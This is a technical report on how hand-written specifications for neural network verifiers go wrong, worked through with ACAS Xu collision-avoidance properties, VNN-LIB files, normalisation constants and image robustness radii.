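# Errors in hand-written neural network specifications and how reviewers can catch them

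## What does a neural network verifier prove, and what does it take on trust?

A neural network verifier is a program used to prove how a trained network behaves on every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tried. It takes the network and a property, which is a formal statement about the network's behaviour. Engineers often write properties by hand, and the files containing them make up the specification. Verification is most appealing where a wrong output could hurt someone, as in aircraft and cars.

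A verifier proves exactly the property it receives, even if that property contains a mistake. For example, someone might write a distance in feet when the network takes distances on a scale from about −0.3 to 0.7, or type "less than" instead of "greater than". A verifier with no bugs can then return a valid proof of a statement nobody intended, and that proof looks the same as a proof of the intended one. This report is about such mistakes, called specification errors.

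### From a network to a yes-or-no question

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. The numbers pass through layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. A very common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, write the rule for layer i as

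> V_i = ReLU(W_i · V_(i−1) + B_i)

where V_i is the list of values in the layer, and W_i and B_i are the weights and constants that training has fixed.

Anyone can evaluate such a network at a single input with ordinary arithmetic, but no one can check every input this way, because a distance or an angle can take infinitely many values. Earlier certification work on the aircraft system described below included 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues consider insufficient to rule out faulty behaviour between the tested points.

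A property has two halves. The precondition, P, picks out the inputs that the property covers, and the requirement, Q, constrains the outputs. With N for the network, the claim to prove has a form that Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, set out as follows:

> for all x, if P(x) then Q(N(x))

No verifier tries every x. It looks for an exception instead, so the question it actually works on, the query, is

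> is there an x with P(x) and not Q(N(x))?

This is logically the same problem, since a claim about all inputs is true exactly when it has no exception. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no such x exists, so the property holds. "Sat" means that one exists, and the verifier outputs it as a counterexample. Some runs end with neither answer because the verifier ran out of time or its approximations were too coarse.

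For a ReLU network, the search is finite but enormous. Each ReLU node either passes its value through or outputs zero. Once that choice is fixed for every node, the whole network is a linear function, and standard linear programming can answer the query. A network with 300 ReLU nodes has up to 2^300 combinations of choices. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, tries a node's two cases separately only when it has to. They often found that splitting on about a tenth of the nodes settled the rest.

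A sat result comes with a counterexample, a list of numbers that anyone can feed to the network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the organisers of this annual competition recomputed the outputs themselves and ignored the ones that the tools had supplied. An unsat result usually comes without any supporting evidence. A specification error that produces a false alarm therefore has a fair chance of being discovered, because somebody will look at the counterexample and find it odd. An error that produces a false proof is harder to notice because there is no counterexample to examine.

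### Five lines of VNN-LIB

The standard text format for these queries is VNN-LIB. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, use a small example from adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and adjusts for traffic in front. The network has three inputs: the car's speed, the relative speed of the other car, and the distance between them. Its one output is a suggested acceleration, and the property requires that acceleration to stay between −3 and 1. In VNN-LIB 1.0 this comes to five lines:

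```
; cruise control: acceleration stays between -3 and 1
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 50.0)))
(assert (and (<= -50.0 X1) (<= X1 50.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X2) (<= X2 150.0)))
(assert (or (< Y0 -3.0) (> Y0 1.0)))
```

Read aloud, with the comparison sign moved back between the two things it compares, the lines are:

1. A comment. The semicolon makes the verifier skip it.
2. "Zero is at most X0, and X0 is at most 50." Names that begin with X are inputs, counted from zero, so this line bounds the car's speed.
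3. "Minus 50 is at most X1, and X1 is at most 50." This is the relative speed.
4. "Zero is at most X2, and X2 is at most 150." This is the distance.
5. "Y0 is below minus 3, or Y0 is above 1." Y0 is the output, and the line describes the behaviour that the property forbids.

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample, so the person writing it has to negate the requirement by hand first.

These lines leave out much of what a reader would want to know. The 50 could be metres per second or miles per hour. The link between X0 and the speed of a car exists only in the author's head, or in a comment that the verifier ignores. The numbers are also easy to get wrong. The formula that Demarchi and colleagues print bounds the acceleration between −3 and 1, but their explanation gives the range as −1 to 3. The formula is probably right, because cars can brake harder than they accelerate. But only somebody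 who knows about cars would see that, and a verifier would process either version without reporting an error.

The network itself is in a second file, in a format called ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two files are separate so that the verifier can work on the file that engineers deploy. If the query contained its own copy of the network, the verifier would prove something about the copy. The drawback is that a VNN-LIB file has no meaning without a network file, and whoever starts the run chooses that file.

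That arrangement leaves several things to trust. If the developers trained the network in another format, the verifier checks only its ONNX translation. ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation covers convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence. Deployed networks also round their numbers, while many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB gives the specification's author no way to state which kind of arithmetic is meant, though its 2026 successor does. Katz and colleagues conceded that they could not guarantee Reluplex's answers because it also rounds numbers.

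Normalisation, the step that causes the most trouble for people who write properties, usually appears in neither file. Developers often normalise measurements before they enter a network, typically by subtracting a mean and dividing by a range, so that feet and radians end up on similar scales. In a running system, separate code does this, so the ONNX file doesn't include the rescaling. The VNN-LIB file contains whatever numbers its author typed. The cruise-control bounds above are right only for a network that takes raw measurements. For any other network, the author must convert every bound, and neither file records whether they did.

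### ACAS Xu and its property 3

The best-known hand-written properties concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises one aircraft, the ownship, on whether to turn away from another, the intruder. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. This size raised concerns about running it on certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to replace the table, which took up less than 3 megabytes in total. Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on these prototype networks and defined ten properties for them. Verification researchers have used these properties as a benchmark ever since.

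The developers removed two of the system's seven inputs and trained a separate network for each combination of their values, which gives 45 networks. The removed inputs are the previous advisory, with five possible values, and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, with nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. In the usual notation, N(2,3) is the network for the second advisory, weak left, and the third time, 5 seconds.

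Each network takes the remaining five inputs and produces five scores, one per advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. "Clear of conflict" means that the ownship can hold its course. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen, whereas classifiers usually choose the highest. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a worked example for the company's MATLAB software, flips the sign of the outputs so that the highest score is chosen. A requirement that a score must not be the minimum therefore becomes a requirement that it must not be the maximum, and each wording is wrong for the other version's networks.

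Property 3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship. In that situation the network must not advise clear of conflict; that is, the score for clear of conflict must not be the lowest of the five. In numbers, the precondition is:

| Input | Unit | Full range | Property 3 | Property 3, network units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder (ρ) | feet | 0 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
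| Angle to intruder, from ownship's heading (θ) | radians | −π to π | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Intruder's heading, relative to ownship's (ψ) | radians | −π to π | at least 3.10 | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| Ownship's speed | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 | at least 980 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 | at least 960 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The last column gives rounded bounds from CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that passes one property to several verifiers. A reader could not recognise a head-on encounter from these bounds. Both kinds of numbers are in use because there are two versions of the networks. According to MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, one version takes feet and radians directly, while the version in the VNN-COMP repository needs rescaled inputs and outputs.

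Katz and colleagues proved property 3 on 42 of the 45 networks and left the other three out of the test. The proof covers fewer cases than the property's English description suggests. Headings run from −π to π radians, and both ends of that range mean the intruder is flying exactly head-on. The condition "at least 3.10" covers only the headings within about 2.4 degrees of head-on on one side. An intruder directly ahead with a heading of −3.12 radians is also moving towards the ownship, as the description requires, but the condition excludes it.

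Two aircraft flying at each other at 980 and 960 feet per second close a gap of 1,800 feet in under one second, and a turn of 3 degrees per second changes little in that time. Property 3 is a reasonable requirement for the network, but proving it does not show that the aircraft avoid collisions. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) note that most verification work examines the network's response to one situation at a time. They analyzed the networks and aircraft together over time and found the early prototype unsafe.

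Even the meaning of an input can differ between documents. Katz and colleagues define ψ as the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's. *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for a different verifier, NNV, describes the third input as "Angle to ownship relative to intruder heading". For an intruder coming straight at the ownship, the value is half a turn under the original definition but zero under NNV's wording. Someone who wrote a specification from NNV's wording would set ψ near zero, which under the original definition describes an intruder flying ahead of the ownship in the same direction, roughly the situation in property 4. The verifier would not flag the error, because zero is a valid heading.

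### A faulty verifier, a faulty network or a faulty property

The field has worked hardest on bugs in the verifier. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks and found that leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, reported some properties as proven even though counterexamples existed. The VNN-COMP competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. Such measures make a verdict more likely to be true of the property in the specification file, but VNN-COMP's scoring does not check whether that property is the right one.

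A network can also violate a correct property, and verification is meant to find such violations. Property 8 applies to a network used when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left. It requires the network to advise either weak left again or clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. The result matched a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

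When a specification contains an error, the verifier still works, and its verdict is correct for the property as written but not for the one the author intended. Improving the verifier or the network does not fix this.

Deciding whether the network or the property is at fault can take some argument. Property 2 says that clear of conflict should never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Reluplex found violations on 35 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later deemed acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexamples led people to decide against the property. If the mistake in the property had led to an unsat result, there would have been no counterexamples to examine, and quite possibly no discussion.

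### Four errors and the verdicts they produce

A scale or unit error makes the precondition cover the wrong inputs. If an author enters a distance range of 1,500 to 1,800 for a network whose distance input runs from −0.33 to 0.68, the verifier checks a region that no aircraft will ever reach, where the property may either hold or fail.

A reversed output condition describes good behaviour instead of the bad behaviour the format requires. For property 3, the file would then describe an input at which clear of conflict is not the lowest score. Any sensible network has many such inputs, so the verifier returns sat and the user reads this as "violated". The more dangerous case is a network that advises clear of conflict at every input in the region. This is the worst possible network for the property, but it passes because the query has no solution.

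A vacuous precondition is one that no input can meet, and it is easy to write by accident. To close the gap in property 3 and cover both sides of the head-on seam, an author should write that ψ is at least 3.10 *or* at most −3.10. If the author writes "and" instead of "or", no heading meets the precondition, so no counterexample can exist and every network satisfies the property.

Finally, the property may cover the wrong range, or the user may run it on the wrong network. Ranges can change when people copy a property. In the 2017 definitions, property 4 has the intruder flying at 700 to 800 feet per second, but the table in MathWorks' benchmark example gives 0 to 400. Both ranges fit the verbal description of an intruder slower than the ownship. MathWorks also followed the competition's practice and ran property 3 on all 45 networks. The property held on 42 and failed on N(1,7), N(1,8) and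 N(1,9), the three that Katz and colleagues had left out. Those networks handle cases where the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation and the previous advisory was clear of conflict. Repeating that advisory seems reasonable in those cases, so the three violations look like false alarms.

The names of the network files make this mix-up easier. MathWorks says the time index comes first and the advisory index second, but in its own example "3_2" means weak right and 1 second, which puts the advisory first. Under the stated rule, "3_2" would mean weak left and 5 seconds.

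| Error | How it could look in property 3 | False verdict it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Scale or unit | Distance bounds in feet for a network that takes normalised inputs | Either a proof or an alarm, about inputs that never occur |
| Reversed output condition | The file describes an input where clear of conflict is not the lowest score | False alarm on a sensible network; false proof on one that misbehaves everywhere in the region |
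| Vacuous precondition | Heading at least 3.10 and at most −3.10 | False proof, whatever the network |
| Wrong range or wrong network | Only one side of the head-on seam; or a run on N(1,7) | False proof if the range is too narrow; false alarm if it is too wide; either one if the network is wrong |

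## What goes wrong when a property and a network use different scales or units?

It helps to do the conversion correctly before looking at how people get it wrong. The ACAS Xu networks in most verification benchmarks expect normalised inputs, and for each input the conversion is

> network value = (physical value − mean) / range

To go back, multiply by the range and add the mean. The developers fixed both constants when they trained the networks. DNNV's *Examples*, part of the documentation for a tool that passes one property to many verifiers, lists them next to the bounds of property 3, the one with an intruder directly ahead and closing:

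| Input | Mean | Range | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | (1,500 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = −0.3035 | (1,800 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = −0.2986 |
| Angle to intruder | 0 | 6.2832 | −0.06 / 6.2832 = −0.0095 | 0.06 / 6.2832 = 0.0095 |
| Intruder's heading | 0 | 6.2832 | 3.10 / 6.2832 = 0.4934 | 3.1416 / 6.2832 = 0.5 |
| Ownship's speed | 650 | 1,100 | (980 − 650) / 1,100 = 0.3 | (1,200 − 650) / 1,100 = 0.5 |
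| Intruder's speed | 600 | 1,200 | (960 − 600) / 1,200 = 0.3 | (1,200 − 600) / 1,200 = 0.5 |

The distance row leaves little room for error. The mean distance is nearly 20,000 feet, so 1,500 feet becomes negative after scaling. The 300-foot window becomes only 0.005 wide, and an error of 0.001 in a bound moves it by 60 feet.

Some of the physical numbers look arbitrary until they are converted to network units. Property 3 requires a speed of at least 980 feet per second for the ownship and 960 for the intruder. Nothing about aviation explains the difference, but both convert to exactly 0.3. Property 1, which concerns a distant and much slower intruder, has a minimum distance of 55,947.691 feet, an ownship speed of at least 1,145 and an intruder speed of at most 60, which convert to 0.6, 0.45 and −0.45. Whoever chose these bounds almost certainly picked round numbers in network units and converted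 them to physical units afterwards. Reviewers can therefore check the constants by looking for round numbers, because a wrong range spoils the pattern. For example, using a range of 1,200 instead of 1,100 for the ownship's speed turns 1,145 into 0.4125 instead of 0.45.

### The same network on two scales

MathWorks notes that the two versions of the ACAS Xu networks share an architecture, even though one takes feet and the other normalised values. A little algebra shows how that can be. In the first layer, an input x with weight w contributes

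> w · (x − mean) / range = (w / range) · x − w · mean / range

Anyone who has the scaling constants can therefore make the network accept feet directly by dividing each first-layer weight by the range and adding the leftover term to the node's bias. A similar change to the last layer handles the outputs, and neither change adds or removes nodes.

The weights are more informative than the file name for telling the versions apart. MathWorks' networks, which need no rescaling, and the original files, which do, both have names of the form ACASXU_run2a_3_2_batch_2000. In *acas.nnet*, a copy of an ACAS Xu network in a text format that its header credits to Kyle Julian of Stanford (2016), the first node has a weight of −0.206 for distance and −0.366 for the ownship's speed. If the network were rebuilt to take feet and feet per second, those weights would be about −0.0000034 and −0.00033. First-layer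 weights of similar size across all five inputs suggest that a network expects normalised values.

Property files also come in both scales, sometimes from the same project. DNNV's documentation converts the bounds of property 3 before applying them. An earlier listing of property 1 in *DNNV*, by Shriver, Xu and colleagues, uses raw feet for the inputs and a raw threshold of 1,500 for the output. Each listing is right for one version of the networks. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) call the unrecorded conversion between property and network an embedding gap.

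### The wrong range for the ownship's speed

A published example shows how small such an error can be. Vehicle is a specification language that lets an author write properties in physical units and put the conversion inside the specification. *The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023) teaches the language with ACAS Xu property 3. As of September 2025, its getting-started chapter converted the ownship's speed with the wrong range. The chapter does not mention a discrepancy, and the calculation below is not from the sources, though all its constants are.

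The .nnet format stores four lists of numbers. As NNet, the format's documentation, explains, the minimum and maximum describe the inputs seen in training and help to keep new inputs within those limits, while the mean and range are for normalisation. The Vehicle chapter has no separate list of ranges. It computes each range as the maximum minus the minimum:

| | Network file | Vehicle tutorial |
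|---|---|---|
| Ownship's speed, minimum | 100 | 0 |
| Ownship's speed, maximum | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Ownship's speed, range used to normalise | 1,100 | 1,200 |
| Distance, maximum | 60,760 | 60,261 |
| Distance, range used to normalise | 60,261 | 60,261 |

With a range of 1,200, property 3's speeds convert as follows:

> (980 − 650) / 1,200 = 0.275
>
> (1,200 − 650) / 1,200 = 0.458

The correct values are 0.300 and 0.500. The network still works on its own scale, so the real speeds behind the tutorial's bounds are

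> 0.275 × 1,100 + 650 = 952.5 feet per second
>
> 0.4583 × 1,100 + 650 = 1,154.2 feet per second

The verifier therefore searches from about 952 to 1,154 feet per second instead of 980 to 1,200. This range includes 27.5 feet per second that property 3 excludes but misses the top 46, about a fifth of the intended interval. A network that wrongly advised "clear of conflict" only at speeds above 1,154 feet per second would pass verification.

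This conclusion assumes that the tutorial's network file is one of the standard normalised networks. If somebody had trained or rebuilt a network with a range of 1,200, the specification would match it. That seems unlikely, because the other constants, including the mean of 650, are the standard ones.

The size of the error depends on how far a speed is from the mean. In general,

> value checked = mean + (value intended − mean) × (true range / range used)

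At 650 feet per second the two ranges agree perfectly, and the gap grows by one foot per second for every 12 beyond that. Property 3 gets off lightly. The tutorial goes on to suggest that readers write all ten properties in a single file, where the other nine would use the same conversion. Four of them have narrow speed ranges near the ends of the scale:

| Property | Intended ownship speed (ft/s) | Speed checked (ft/s) | Share of intended range covered |
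|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 980 to 1,200 | 952.5 to 1,154.2 | 79% |
| 4 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 970.8 to 1,154.2 | 77% |
| 1 and 2 | 1,145 to 1,200 | 1,103.8 to 1,154.2 | 17% |
| 9 | 100 to 150 | 145.8 to 191.7 | 8% |

A proof of property 9 under this conversion would be almost entirely about speeds that the property does not mention.

The error is not visible in the tutorial's own output. The tutorial applies property 3 to a network called acasXu_1_7 and reports a counterexample with the ownship at 980 feet per second, the intruder at 960 and a distance just under 1,800 feet. MathWorks also found property 3 violated on N(1,7), using the correct scale, so the two verdicts agree. But the tutorial got 980 by converting the network's input for ownship speed, 0.275, with the wrong range. The correct speed is 952.5, which lies outside property 3's precondition, so the input is not a counterexample to the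 property that Katz and colleagues defined. Converting the printed values correctly would change that input to 0.300, and the violation might or might not appear.

The only repair the file needs is to change the minimum speed from 0 to 100. The tutorial also gives the maximum distance as 60,261 feet, while the documented maximum is 60,760. The subtraction needs 60,261 because that is the normalisation range, but a reviewer could easily mistake it for a typing error and "correct" it to 60,760. This would change the range by less than one per cent, but property 3's distances are far from the mean, so its window would move from 1,500–1,800 feet to about 1,650–1,948 and miss half the intended distances. Leaving 60,261 in place also causes a problem, because the same number limits the valid inputs and property 1 loses the last 499 feet of a band that is only 4,812 feet deep. Keeping limits and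 normalisation constants in separate lists, as the network file does, avoids both problems.

### Feet labelled as metres

The same chapter has an unrelated problem with units. Its comments give the distance in metres and both speeds in metres per second, but Katz and colleagues use feet and feet per second, as do MathWorks, NNV, and Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*. The values also fit feet better than metres. The maximum distance of 60,760 feet is within two feet of ten nautical miles, whereas 60,760 metres matches no obvious distance. A speed of 1,200 metres per second would be about three and a half times the speed of sound, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe 1,145 feet per second, near the top of the range, as just over Mach 1.

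Because the label is only a comment, it doesn't change the verdict, but it does change what a reader thinks the verdict means. Someone who believes the comment will think that property 3 covers an intruder 4,900 to 5,900 feet away, about three times the real distance. A rough calculation of the time to collision would not expose the mistake, because distance and speed have the same wrong label and the units cancel. The result is under a second whether the values are read in feet or metres.

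The label causes an error when somebody relies on it to add a property to the file. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define a near mid-air collision as separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose an engineer wants a new property in which the network must order a turn whenever an intruder is within that horizontal distance. The comment gives the unit as metres, so the engineer converts 500 feet and types 152. Because the network's input is in feet, the property covers only intruders within 152 feet, and a proof of it leaves out those between 152 and 500 feet away.

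The bias reverses for the opposite kind of requirement. If the network must give "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is more than 10,000 metres away, and the engineer types 10,000, the verifier checks every distance above 10,000 feet, which is about 3,050 metres. A network that correctly orders a turn at 4,000 metres would then trigger a false alarm. The direction of the bias from a unit error in a distance depends on whether the property covers distances below the bound or above it.

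### An output threshold of 1,500

The outputs need no conversion for Property 3. The property only concerns whether one score is lower than the others, and the ACAS Xu networks use the same mean and positive range for all five scores, so rescaling doesn't change their order. If each score had its own mean and range, the scores would have to be converted before they could be compared.

Property 1 is different because it sets an absolute limit. When the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for clear of conflict must be at most 1,500. The output mean is 7.5189 and the range 373.9499, which gives

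> (1,500 − 7.5189) / 373.9499 = 3.991

CAISAR's property file for the normalised networks has this number, 3.9911. An author who converts the five inputs and forgets the output leaves the limit at 1,500, and on the network's scale that stands for a real score of

> 1,500 × 373.9499 + 7.5189 = 560,932

The limit is then about 375 times too generous. MathWorks proved property 1 on all 45 existing networks with the right threshold, so the mistaken property can be proved on all 45 too, because a score that never exceeds 1,500 never exceeds 560,932. The results would differ only for a bad network, such as one from a later training run that scored 50,000 in this region. The mistaken property would still hold for that network, although the correct one would fail.

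A missing conversion may be easier to notice than a partial one. Raw values in feet are far larger than a normalised network's usual inputs, and they can push its scores past 1,500, which is high enough to make somebody investigate. Doing most of the conversion removes that warning.

The reverse mistake is to use 3.99 with a network that produces raw scores. This requires a score below the overall mean of 7.52, which is far stricter than the original requirement and likely to cause false alarms. One safeguard is to convert the output back before comparing it, so that the familiar 1,500 stays in the file. Another ACAS Xu specification in CAISAR does this.

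Rounding the constants, by contrast, hardly matters. MathWorks prints the output constants as 7.52 and 373.95, and the threshold still comes to 3.991. CAISAR's second file rounds the mean distance to 19,791, which moves every distance by about an inch. Only the rounding of π deserves a second look. Shriver and colleagues list property 1 with angles from −3.14 to 3.14. This leaves out less than a tenth of a degree at each end, but the ends of the heading range are where head-on encounters lie.

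### A radius of 2/255

Most verification work on images concerns local robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input do not change the network's classification. An author sets a radius, such as 2/255, that limits how much each pixel may change. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and an 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, so a change of 1/255 is one level.

Image networks commonly normalise by subtracting the mean of the training images and dividing by their standard deviation, which does the job of the range in the ACAS Xu formula. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a pixel change of 2/255 becomes 8/255 in network units. The order of operations now matters. If the author normalises the image and then allows 2/255 around the result, the real change is

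> 2/255 × 0.25 = 0.5/255

The verifier checks a quarter of the intended radius, which is half a pixel level. Pixels in an 8-bit image change by whole levels, so this radius allows no change. The region contains infinitely many real-valued inputs, but the only 8-bit image in it is the original. For 8-bit images, a proof that the network classifies the region consistently therefore establishes no more than running the network once on the original.

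Shriver and colleagues give a specification that works this way. It loads a handwritten digit, subtracts 0.1307, divides by 0.3081, and then applies a radius of 2/255 to the normalised image. In pixel values, that radius is 0.62/255, again less than one brightness level. Their text accurately describes the image as normalised, but a reader used to radii in pixel values could still take 2/255 to mean two brightness levels.

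The difference affects their small evaluation too. Of the 12 networks they ran, three normalise their inputs and nine do not. They wrote one set of properties for each group, changed only the line that normalises the image, and report a radius of 0.008 for both. That radius is about two levels for the nine networks and 0.63 of a level for the three, which makes the property easier to prove for the three. The results table combines both groups. This is fine for showing that the tool can run five verifiers, which is the table's purpose, but it would mislead anyone who compared the robustness of the networks.

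One of those five verifiers, MIPVerify, had a crude defence against scale errors because it assumes that inputs lie between 0 and 1. Normalising with the constants above turns a black pixel into −0.42 and a white one into 2.82, which breaks the assumption, so DNNV reported that the verifier did not support the properties. Shriver and colleagues then switched off the check to obtain results, and two of the later runs failed because the inputs broke the assumption. A similar check would catch an author who forgot to convert ACAS Xu distances, since no normalised ACAS Xu input should be larger than 0.68. It would not catch the Vehicle tutorial's speeds, because 0.275 and 0.458 are both plausible inputs.

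### Which way each mistake pushes the verdict

The actual width of a region is always the intended width multiplied by the true range or standard deviation and divided by the divisor the author used. The table shows this calculation for an image radius of 2/255 and for property 3's ownship speed window, which is 220 feet per second wide.

| What the author did | Image radius tested (true standard deviation 0.25) | Width of speed window tested (true range 1,100) |
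|---|---|---|
| Divided once, correctly | 2/255 | 220 ft/s |
| Did not divide | 0.5/255 | 242,000 ft/s |
| Divided twice | 8/255 | 0.2 ft/s |
| Used another network's or dataset's constant | 1.6/255 (with 0.3081) | 202 ft/s (with 1,200) |

Image inputs are divided by a standard deviation, which is usually below 1, while ACAS Xu inputs are divided by ranges that are all above 1. Forgetting to divide therefore makes an image region too small and an aircraft region too large, and dividing twice does the opposite. This means a missing conversion doesn't always make a property too weak.

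If the centre of the tested region is correct, its size determines which verdict can be trusted. When the tested region lies inside the intended one, as happens when an image radius is too small, a counterexample is still genuine, but a proof leaves part of the intended region unchecked and can be false for the region as a whole. When the tested region contains the intended one, as happens when the radius is too large, a proof is stronger than necessary, but a counterexample may lie outside the intended region and be a false alarm.

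The mismatch often moves the centre of the input region as well, and then neither a sat nor an unsat result can be trusted. With no conversion, property 3's distance of 1,500 feet becomes 1,500 × 60,261 + 19,791, or about 90 million feet (roughly 17,000 miles), with the ownship travelling at more than 200 miles per second. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and inputs so far from its training data will probably fall on one of the outermost pieces, where a single advisory tends to have the lowest score throughout. The verifier is then likely to return a definite answer quickly, and which advisory has the lowest score determines whether that answer is sat or unsat.

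Converting the bounds twice puts property 3 at the other extreme. The second conversion treats −0.3035 as a distance in feet and 0.3 as a speed in feet per second, so the verifier checks two almost stationary aircraft in almost the same place, with headings about 28 degrees apart. Running a property file written for the normalised networks on the version that takes feet has the same effect. In one of MathWorks' simulated encounters, the network advises a strong left turn once the separation is close to zero. If it does something similar here, clear of conflict does not have the lowest score and property 3 holds. A property that requires clear of conflict for distant intruders, such as property 10, would then fail there. If the file also limits inputs to their valid physical range, a badly scaled bound can leave no input to check.

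Normalizing with constants from another dataset distorts an image in a less obvious way. Suppose a network was trained on images with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, but the author copies 0.1307 and 0.3081 from the digit example. A mid-grey pixel of 0.5 becomes 1.199 in network units, which corresponds to a light grey of 0.80 under the network's own normalization. A white pixel corresponds to 1.21, above the maximum of 1. The verifier then tests robustness around a washed-out image instead of the real one.

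Whether anyone notices the error depends on the output condition. If the property requires the correct class, the network may well misclassify the washed-out picture, and the verifier then returns a counterexample at or near the centre of the region. The specification by Shriver and colleagues instead requires the network to predict the same class throughout the region as it does for the centre image. A network that gives the same wrong answer across the whole region satisfies that condition, so the bad constants go unnoticed.

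## How does an output condition come to say the opposite of what was meant?

An output condition can be backwards even when every number in the file is on the right scale. Whoever writes a VNN-LIB file has to negate the requirement, but the grammar that Roy and colleagues set out for version 2.0 has no "not", only "and", "or" and six comparisons. Unless a compiler for a higher-level language does the negation, the writer must do it by hand, changing every "and" to "or", every "or" to "and", and every comparison to its opposite, so that "at most" becomes "greater than".

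### Two readings of the same file

Kaulen and colleagues explain that, under the competition's rules, a VNN-LIB file defines a counterexample, so unsat means that the verifier has proved the property. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023), the notation follows that of researchers who build satisfiability solvers. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes negating the desired property as usual practice in verification generally.

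Several descriptions of VNN-LIB present the file as the desired behaviour instead. Alberti and colleagues give a general formula for a VNN-LIB specification, which in simplified form is

> for all x, if a ≤ x ≤ b, then c ≤ f(x) ≤ d, and output p is at most every output in K

where f is the network, a to d are bounds, and K is a set of other outputs. Demarchi and colleagues, who proposed the format, treat the output part as a "safe zone". The NNV tutorial explains the line `y1 <= y2` as a demand that the first score must not exceed the second. *TorchVNNLIB*, a post by the developer of a program that converts VNN-LIB files into a faster format, interprets its own example the same way.

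The software behind these descriptions probably follows the competition's rule, since NNV competes in VNN-COMP and CAISAR gets the accepted verdicts on property 3. But a person who learns the format from the description could misread a file. Property 3's file contains four comparisons, which together hold when the score for clear of conflict is no higher than any other score. They describe a counterexample, an input at which the network wrongly advises clear of conflict. Someone who read them as a desired property, as in Alberti and colleagues' formula, would think the network had to advise clear of conflict at every input in the region, and so to hold course towards an oncoming aircraft.

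If an author copies the cruise-control requirement without negating it, the output condition in the file is that the acceleration lies between −3 and 1. The verifier then returns sat almost at once, with a counterexample whose acceleration is, say, 0.2. That value meets the requirement, so anyone who looks at it will suspect the file.

Here, "sat" shows only that at least one input leads to an acceptable acceleration, so a network that brakes at −8 for every other input gets the same answer. If the same user takes "sat" to mean "the property is satisfied", they may mistake the result for the proof they hoped for and miss the original error. Tools also report results in different words. MathWorks prints "verified" or "violated", CAISAR prints "Valid" or "Invalid", and NNV returns 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. NNV's 1 therefore corresponds to unsat, which is easy to get wrong in a script that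 combines several tools.

The competition can catch a tool that interprets a file backwards, but not an author's mistake in writing the file. Brix and colleagues report that in 2021 a majority vote settled disagreements between tools. Since 2022, a tool that reports sat has had to supply a valid counterexample. A tool that mistook property 3's file for a description of the desired behaviour would submit inputs that do not meet the file's constraints, and would lose points. If the file itself is backwards, all the tools agree with each other and none loses points.

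Version 2.0 of the standard defines sat formally, but whether the assertions describe something bad depends on what their author wanted to find out. For instance, when Katz and colleagues compared the speed of several solvers, they used eight queries of the form "this output is at least c" that they knew to be satisfiable. A sat answer to one of these queries did not mean that anything was wrong with the network.

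### Negating property 3

Property 3 requires that clear of conflict does not have the lowest score. With Y0 as that score, at least one of the other four must be lower:

> Y1 < Y0 or Y2 < Y0 or Y3 < Y0 or Y4 < Y0

The negation is

> Y0 ≤ Y1 and Y0 ≤ Y2 and Y0 ≤ Y3 and Y0 ≤ Y4

Separate assertions in VNN-LIB must all hold together, so the file needs no explicit "and":

```
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
(assert (<= Y0 Y2))
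(assert (<= Y0 Y3))
(assert (<= Y0 Y4))
```

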